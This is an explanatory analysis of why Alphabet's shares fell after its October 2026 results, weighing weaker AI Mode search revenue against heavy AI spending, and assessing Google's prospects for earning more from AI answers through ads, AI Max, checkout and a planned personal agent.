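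Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, called the fall in the shares an overreaction and said that what he saw as a dip in revenue was temporary. He said Google had "always been pretty good" at finding ways to make money from such technology. Google's history supports him, though it doesn't show that AI Mode will earn as much as ordinary search. If he is right, the shares were cheap after the fall. By 2 November, Jadeja was asking whether this was a chance to buy.

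Other accounts gave more weight to spending. Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, attributed the fall to concern about the cost of AI. Ryan Lee of Direxion, a fund company, called the results a "bad combination", because using up so much cash is harder to justify when AI isn't bringing in enough money and the core business isn't growing fast enough to compensate.

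Helena Ward of EconoTimes wrote two articles about the fall that Thursday, 76 minutes apart. The first headline was about AI Mode's earnings, and the second was about spending.

These opinions are evidence of what professional investors were discussing, but they do not establish why people sold. Shmulik, Jones, Lee and Wagner all commented on Wednesday, before most of the selling, and none reported asking a sample of sellers for their reasons.

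### The comparison with July

Alphabet's second-quarter results, published in July, help to separate the two explanations. Total revenue beat forecasts by 2.2%, but the shares dipped because free cash flow had turned negative and Alphabet had raised its spending plan, according to *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026).

| | July results | October results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in search revenue | 17% | 12% |
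| Growth in YouTube ads | 13% | 9% |
| Growth in Cloud revenue | 82% | 103% |
| Total revenue against forecasts | 2.2% above | 0.3% below |
| Free cash flow | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Spending plan for 2026 | Raised | Unchanged |
| Reaction of the shares | Dipped | Fell 12.6% |

Alphabet's shares fell more after its October results than after its July results, and much weaker advertising growth may well be the reason. If investors had cared only about the spending plan, the shares should have fallen more in July, because in October Alphabet left its 2026 plan unchanged and repeated its earlier warning about 2027.

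However, cash flow was also worse in October, and a second negative quarter in a row was harder for investors to treat as an exception. Expectations for Cloud may have risen, which would explain why growth of 103% failed to impress some investors. The comparison makes it unlikely that search played only a small part, but it can't separate the effect of search from that of YouTube or the larger cash shortfall.

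### Why one price can't divide the blame

The shortfall in search revenue was $1.6 billion for the quarter, which would come to $6.4 billion over a year. Alphabet's value fell by $482 billion, about 75 times that annual figure. If search caused most of the fall, investors must have lowered their expectations for many years ahead.

A small change in expectations is enough to do this. In a simple textbook model, the value of a company depends on how much cash it will pay out next year, how fast that amount will grow, and the yearly return that investors require:

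value = cash next year ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will pay out $100 next year, the payments will grow by 5% a year forever, and investors require a return of 8%. The company is worth $100 ÷ 0.03, or about $3,333. Three different changes would each reduce that value by about 12.6%.

| What investors now believe | Cash next year | Required return | Growth rate | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
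| Before the results | $100 | 8% | 5% | $3,333 |
| Growth will be slower | $100 | 8% | 4.57% | $2,915 |
| The company is riskier | $100 | 8.43% | 5% | $2,915 |
| Payments will always be lower | $87.40 | 8% | 5% | $2,913 |

Weaker search could lead investors to expect slower growth. A trillion dollars of commitments could make Alphabet seem riskier, and data centers that need constant replacement could permanently reduce the cash left for shareholders. The share price would be almost the same in each case, so the price can't show which belief changed. Investors probably changed their minds about all three.

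Interest rates did not cause the shares to fall that day. The yield on ten-year government bonds dropped from 5.05% to 4.94%, which would normally help share prices.

The two effects may not simply add up either, as Lee's "bad combination" implies. Suppose the spending news alone would have lowered the shares by 4%, and the search news alone by 5%. If together they lowered the shares by 12%, the other three percentage points would come from the combination. Search was supposed to pay for the data centers, so doubts about search make the spending look riskier.

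Any good news also makes it harder to estimate how much of the fall was about search. If Cloud's results would have raised the shares by 3% on their own, the bad news must have lowered them by more than 12.6%. If investors were instead disappointed with Cloud, it was part of the bad news. Shmulik's remark about hopes of 115% growth leaves it unclear whether Cloud raised or lowered the shares.

Later share prices are not much better as a test, because a recovery could come from lower interest rates, a large Cloud contract or a rise in the value of SpaceX as well as from investors no longer worrying about AI Mode. Changes in analysts' long-term forecasts for search revenue would be more direct evidence. If analysts cut those forecasts sharply after the call while leaving their estimates of capital spending alone, search would be the more likely cause of most of the fall.

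## Can Google raise what AI Mode earns?

Google can probably earn more from AI Mode than it did in the third quarter of 2026, because AI Mode still had no ads in many countries. It is much less certain that an AI Mode query will ever earn as much as an ordinary one. Searches on phones and YouTube's short videos also earned less than the older formats at first, and Google took more than three years to deal with the problem in each case. But both formats had more obvious places for ads than a written answer does.

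Suppose that 6.8% of searches happen in AI Mode, as Similarweb estimates, and that each earns half as much as an ordinary search. If they earned as much as ordinary searches, search revenue would rise by roughly 3.5%, or about $2.2 billion a quarter.

Revenue growth might not speed up even if the gap in revenue per search narrowed, because AI Mode's share of searches is still growing. If that share doubled to 13.6% while the gap shrank from 50% to 25%, the shortfall would stay at 3.4% of what Google would earn if all searches brought in the same revenue.

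### More ads in AI answers

The simplest step is to sell ads in AI Mode in more countries. On the day of the results, Google said it was bringing them to ten more, including India, Nigeria, Australia and Canada. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* that Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow in the fourth quarter. None of this could have helped third-quarter revenue. The effect will vary by country, since advertisers usually pay far less for a click in Nigeria than in Britain.

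In the US, Google has also introduced "multi-turn" ads, which can appear when someone asks a follow-up question, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). An ad next to the flat-footed runner's fifth question, about which shop has a wide fitting in stock, should be worth more than one next to her first, about knee pain. It may also annoy her less. PPC Land reports that Dan Taylor, a Google advertising executive, has said that ads shown too early in a conversation feel "intrusive" and create "a trust problem".

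Some AI Mode answers now carry several ads. *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (Schwartz, 2026) reported up to four in a single answer, though Schwartz wasn't sure this was new. Four has also been Google's official maximum above ordinary results since 2016. A week later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described an answer with four sponsored placements for people shopping at local retailers.

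The invented figures for the running-shoe ads give an idea of what extra ad places are worth. Three ads on an ordinary results page earned 12 cents per query. For the table, we assume that each ad in AI Mode gets three-quarters as many clicks as it would on that page, at the same price.

| Ads shown in AI Mode | Revenue per query | Share of ordinary revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 6 cents | 50% |
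| Two | 8.25 cents | 69% |
| Three | 9 cents | 75% |

The second ad adds a good deal of revenue, but the third adds much less and a fourth would add even less, because few people click that far down. Most of the remaining gap comes from people clicking less often, which Google can't fix by adding ad slots. A screenshot of an answer with four ads doesn't show how many answers have ads.

Google is also extending the ads it began testing in AI Overviews in October 2024. If Schindler is right that pages with Overviews earn about as much as pages without them, Google has less lost revenue to make up there than in AI Mode. An ad inside an Overview raises revenue only if it adds clicks rather than taking them from the ads above and below.

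Schindler told investors in October that tests of ads in AI Mode had shown "promising results", but he gave no figures. The phrase could mean that people clicked on the ads, that advertisers made sales, or that users kept coming back despite the ads. Only clicks directly raise revenue at today's prices. Abu-Fadel also concludes that the quarter's results do not show how quickly the gap will narrow.

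### AI Max and the problem of long questions

AI Max is Google's software for matching ads to the long questions that few advertisers have bid on. When an advertiser turns it on, Google looks for suitable searches beyond the keywords the advertiser chose. AI Max can also rewrite the ad using material from the advertiser's website and send the user to the most relevant page. Google recommends it as one of the best ways to get ads into AI Mode and AI Overviews.

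AI Max can raise revenue in two ways. It lets Google show an ad on a query that nobody had bid on, and it brings more bidders into auctions that already had some. In the earlier example, shop B paid $1.50 a click because that was enough to beat shop A. Suppose AI Max brings in shop C, which bids $1.80 and has the same 4% chance of a click as B. B still wins with its bid of $2, but now pays $1.80. Google's average revenue from the query rises from 6 cents to 7.2 cents, although the user sees the same ad.

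Google says that advertisers who adopt AI Max get 27% more conversions at a similar cost per sale or return on their spending. When it announced the product in May 2025, it said the typical gain was 14%, rising to 27% for campaigns that had mostly relied on narrowly matched keywords.

If an advertiser gets 27% more sales at the same cost per sale, it also pays Google 27% more. Google's total revenue wouldn't necessarily rise by 27% if every advertiser switched on AI Max, because some of the extra sales are taken from rival advertisers who would otherwise have won the click, and some may come from the same advertiser's other campaigns. Google, which sells AI Max, also chose the comparison behind the 27% figure.

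### Offers and purchases

Google is testing an ad format called Direct Offers, which lets a shop show a special price to someone who seems close to buying. Google says the offer now appears inside the AI Mode answer. Travel companies such as Booking and Expedia are due to get the same option for people planning trips.

A discount makes a sale more likely but less profitable. In the earlier example, a shop made $45 on a pair of shoes and one click in ten led to a sale, so a click was worth $4.50. A $10 discount cuts the profit to $35, so the shop can afford to pay more per click only if at least 13 in 100 clicks lead to a sale. If the discount mostly goes to people who would have bought anyway, the shop will bid less.

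Checkout inside search has no such drawback. Some American shoppers can already buy from certain retailers without leaving AI Mode, so fewer of them should give up halfway through an unfamiliar shop's payment form. If one click in eight led to a sale instead of one in ten, a click would be worth about $5.60 to the shop, and competition could push up the price of a click.

Google could also take a commission on each sale. That revenue wouldn't depend on the number of clicks, but the shop would pay the commission out of the same $45, leaving less for ads. PPC Land reports that Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's ads and commerce business, presented 2026 as the year when AI agents that shop for people would come into practical use. But checkout in AI Mode is too new to tell whether it will add to Google's revenue or only replace ad revenue.

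### The precedent of phones

Pichai has compared the current change to the move to phones more than a decade ago, according to 金融界's *谷歌2027路线图曝光，要把搜索变成替人办事的私人AI助手* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider. The comparison is fair, because phones also brought Google many more searches that earned less each. Investors were alarmed then too, and Google's shares fell about 8% in one day in January 2012 after it reported that the average price of a click had dropped.

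Clicks on phones were cheap because people found it awkward to type card numbers on a small screen, many shops had websites that hardly worked on a phone, and shops couldn't tell when someone searched on a phone and then bought in person. Google's growth in countries where clicks cost less also lowered the average price.

| Quarter | Paid clicks | Cost-per-click | The two combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
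| Fourth quarter of 2011 | +34% | −8% | +23% |
| Second quarter of 2012 | +42% | −16% | +19% |
| Third quarter of 2012 | +33% | −15% | +13% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

The first three rows include clicks on ads that Google placed on other companies' sites, so they are not strictly comparable with the last.

In 2012 clicks were soaring and their price was falling, whereas in 2026 growth in clicks slowed and the average price rose. People using phones clicked on ads but bought too little afterwards, a problem that better websites and payment systems could solve. If AI Mode's problem is a shortage of clicks, those remedies will not be enough.

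Google also had a powerful way to raise the price of phone ads. In 2013 it moved all advertisers to "enhanced campaigns", which covered phones as well as computers by default, so many businesses that had ignored phones began bidding for ads on them. Google later made room for a third ad above the results on phones. Like the 2013 change, AI Max brings advertisers into auctions they would not have entered themselves, but they have to switch it on.

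By April 2015, about three and a half years after its average click price began to fall, Google was saying that the price would have been rising if not for cheap video ads on YouTube. Google never published revenue per search on phones and computers, so outsiders can't tell when, or whether, the gap between the two closed completely. Its search revenue kept growing throughout because phones added so many searches.

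### The precedent of short videos

YouTube Shorts, the short vertical videos that Google introduced to compete with TikTok, are a more recent example with better data. Google began putting ads in Shorts in 2022. YouTube's ad revenue fell by 2% in the third quarter of that year and by 8% in the fourth, partly because viewers were moving to Shorts from longer videos, which carried more ads, and partly because the advertising market was weak.

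In April 2024 Google said that US earnings from Shorts, relative to ads in longer videos, had more than doubled in a year. Schindler at one point told investors that the gap was starting to close, which AdExchanger attributed partly to a new option for brands to buy the first ad in the feed. Alphabet said that by October 2025 Shorts earned more per hour of viewing in the US than ads in longer videos did.

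That took a little over three years, and it is the strongest evidence in Google's favor. Under the same chief business officer, Google took a popular format that was losing money and made it earn more than the format it replaced. If AI Mode followed the same schedule from its first ad tests in 2025, it would catch up in about 2028.

But Shorts offers more chances to show ads than AI Mode does. Every time a viewer swipes to the next video, YouTube can show an ad that fills the screen, which gives it dozens of chances an hour. A conversation in AI Mode has a handful, and each ad shares the screen with an answer the user is trying to read.

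Someone who asks AI Mode which shoes are best for flat feet wants impartial advice, which a viewer doesn't expect from an ad between two comedy clips. They may wonder whether a shop paid to appear in the answer. Google promises clear labels, as Sood notes, but people who notice a label may skip the ad. People have had two decades to get used to this compromise on ordinary results pages.

### Why the gap might stay

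The pessimistic case is that AI Mode earns less because it works well. If an answer gives users what they need, they click less, so Google has fewer clicks to sell however many ads it shows. Shorts also looked hard to earn money from until Google found formats that suited them. But revenue could fall even if only some clicks disappear. If AI Mode permanently removes a third of paid clicks, the average price of the rest has to rise by half to keep revenue level.

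The other worry is that users will leave if Google shows too many ads. Suppose Google earns 5 cents from each of a user's 90 ordinary searches and 2.5 cents from each of her 10 AI Mode queries, or $4.75 in total. If more ads raised its AI Mode earnings from her by 50%, Google would gain 12.5 cents. But if the ads made one in 39 such users stop using both kinds of search, Google would be no better off.

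An annoyed user would probably take only some of her questions elsewhere. If she left AI Mode but kept using ordinary search, Google would lose very little, and it might even gain if she asked the same questions there. The risk to Google grows as people start to use one assistant for everything.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, a rival to AI Mode, in the US in February 2026. The ads appear below the answers, and only for people on the free and cheapest paid plans. In March OpenAI said the test was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. That is about 0.04% of the $253 billion a year that Google earns from "Search and other" at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI, which was raising money, reportedly gave investors a forecast of $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, about 1% of Google's figure, and $100 billion by 2030.

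The early ChatGPT figures show that advertisers will pay to appear beside AI answers, but not whether such ads earn as much as search ads. OpenAI has not published revenue per question, and a new format attracts money from brands that want to try it.

Other companies have avoided or dropped ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced ads in 2024 and later dropped them because it thought they would make people doubt its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would not carry ads. Both rely mainly on paying customers. A free service for more than a billion people is harder to fund that way, so Google's users are more likely to end up choosing between assistants with ads than avoiding ads altogether.

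### The cost of an AI answer

Google's profit also depends on costs, and an AI answer costs more to produce than a page of links. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Morgan Stanley estimated that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent, which would put the AI exchange at about 2 cents.

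That cost has fallen steeply. Pichai (2024) said that Google had cut the cost of queries with AI Overviews by more than 90% in 18 months, while doubling the size of the model behind them. According to Alphabet, he said in February 2026 that the unit cost of running Gemini had fallen by 78% over the previous year. The second figure covers Gemini in general, and the cost of an AI Mode answer may have fallen by less because it can involve many background searches and a lot of text.

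Cheaper answers can raise profit per query even if revenue per query stays the same. The amounts below are invented, apart from the 78%.

| Type of query | Revenue | Computing cost | What is left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary search | 5.00 cents | 0.20 cents | 4.80 cents |
| AI Mode | 2.50 cents | 1.00 cent | 1.50 cents |
| AI Mode with costs 78% lower | 2.50 cents | 0.22 cents | 2.28 cents |
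| AI Mode with revenue 50% higher | 3.75 cents | 1.00 cent | 2.75 cents |

In this example, the fall in costs raises profit per AI Mode query by about half with no extra ads. But even if computing were free, Google would keep 2.5 cents per query, barely half of what it keeps from an ordinary search. Savings help most while answers are expensive, and once answers are cheap, only more revenue can close the gap with ordinary search.

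Total costs can also rise while the cost of each answer falls. Google's figures for May 2026 imply 16 times as many AI Mode queries as a year earlier. With that increase, even if each query cost 78% less, the total bill would be about three and a half times as large.

Profit also depends on payments to partners. Google pays Apple 36% of the revenue from search ads in Safari, so if a search there earns 5 cents, Google keeps 3.2 cents before other costs. If a query in Google's own app earned 4 cents and no partner took a share, Google would keep all 4 cents before other costs. AI Mode could hurt profit less than revenue if it encourages people to open Google's app directly, but Google has not said whether it does.

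### What happened after the results

On 30 October, the day after the shares fell, a user named Len Raleigh posted on X that the AI Mode button had disappeared from his search bar. Some sites took this as a sign that Google was retreating from AI Mode, but Rijo found very little evidence for that. Raleigh had lost the button in one private browsing session in Chrome, still had it on other machines, and called the change a test. Barry Schwartz of Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce the disappearance, and Google had not commented.

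If Google did run such a test, it may have removed the button for a few people to measure AI Mode's effects. Comparing people who have the button with people who don't may be the best way to find out how many AI Mode queries replace ordinary searches and how much revenue Google loses as a result. This is a guess, but it fits the facts at least as well as the idea that Google is giving up on AI Mode.

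Google's later changes point the other way. On 20 November, Dent (2026) reported in *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* that the company was promoting its AI more heavily on the desktop home page despite complaints from users and its own employees. Later that month, the AI Mode button was still there and now let users switch in both directions between AI Mode and ordinary search, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*. An easy way back to the results page might help revenue if people use it when they are ready to buy.

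A bigger change may follow in 2027. Schwartz (2026), citing Business Insider, reports in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* that Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, told some employees in October about a plan to turn search into a "personal knowledge agent". The agent would learn from people's interests and connected apps, and carry out tasks they had approved. McNeal (2026) notes in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive 'personal knowledge agent'* that users would have to share more of their personal information. The plan has no launch date or rollout schedule, according to EconoTimes' *Internal Google Roadmap Envisions Search That Learns, Advises and Acts* (2026).

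Such an agent would make the present difficulty with advertising worse. 金融界 points out that an AI that answers directly and acts for its user leaves fewer chances to show ads. If the runner tells the agent to replace her worn-out shoes and it orders the same pair from the cheapest shop, she sees no ad. Google could charge the shop for the sale, but a shop will pay only if that makes the agent more likely to choose it, and the runner will want an agent that chooses in her interest.

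As part of the plan, Google also wants AI to run Discover, its feed of suggested articles, and to write new items on subjects that nobody has covered. People can use the feed without searching, and it has room for ads between items, much as Shorts do. If it succeeded, ad revenue could grow without any increase in queries.
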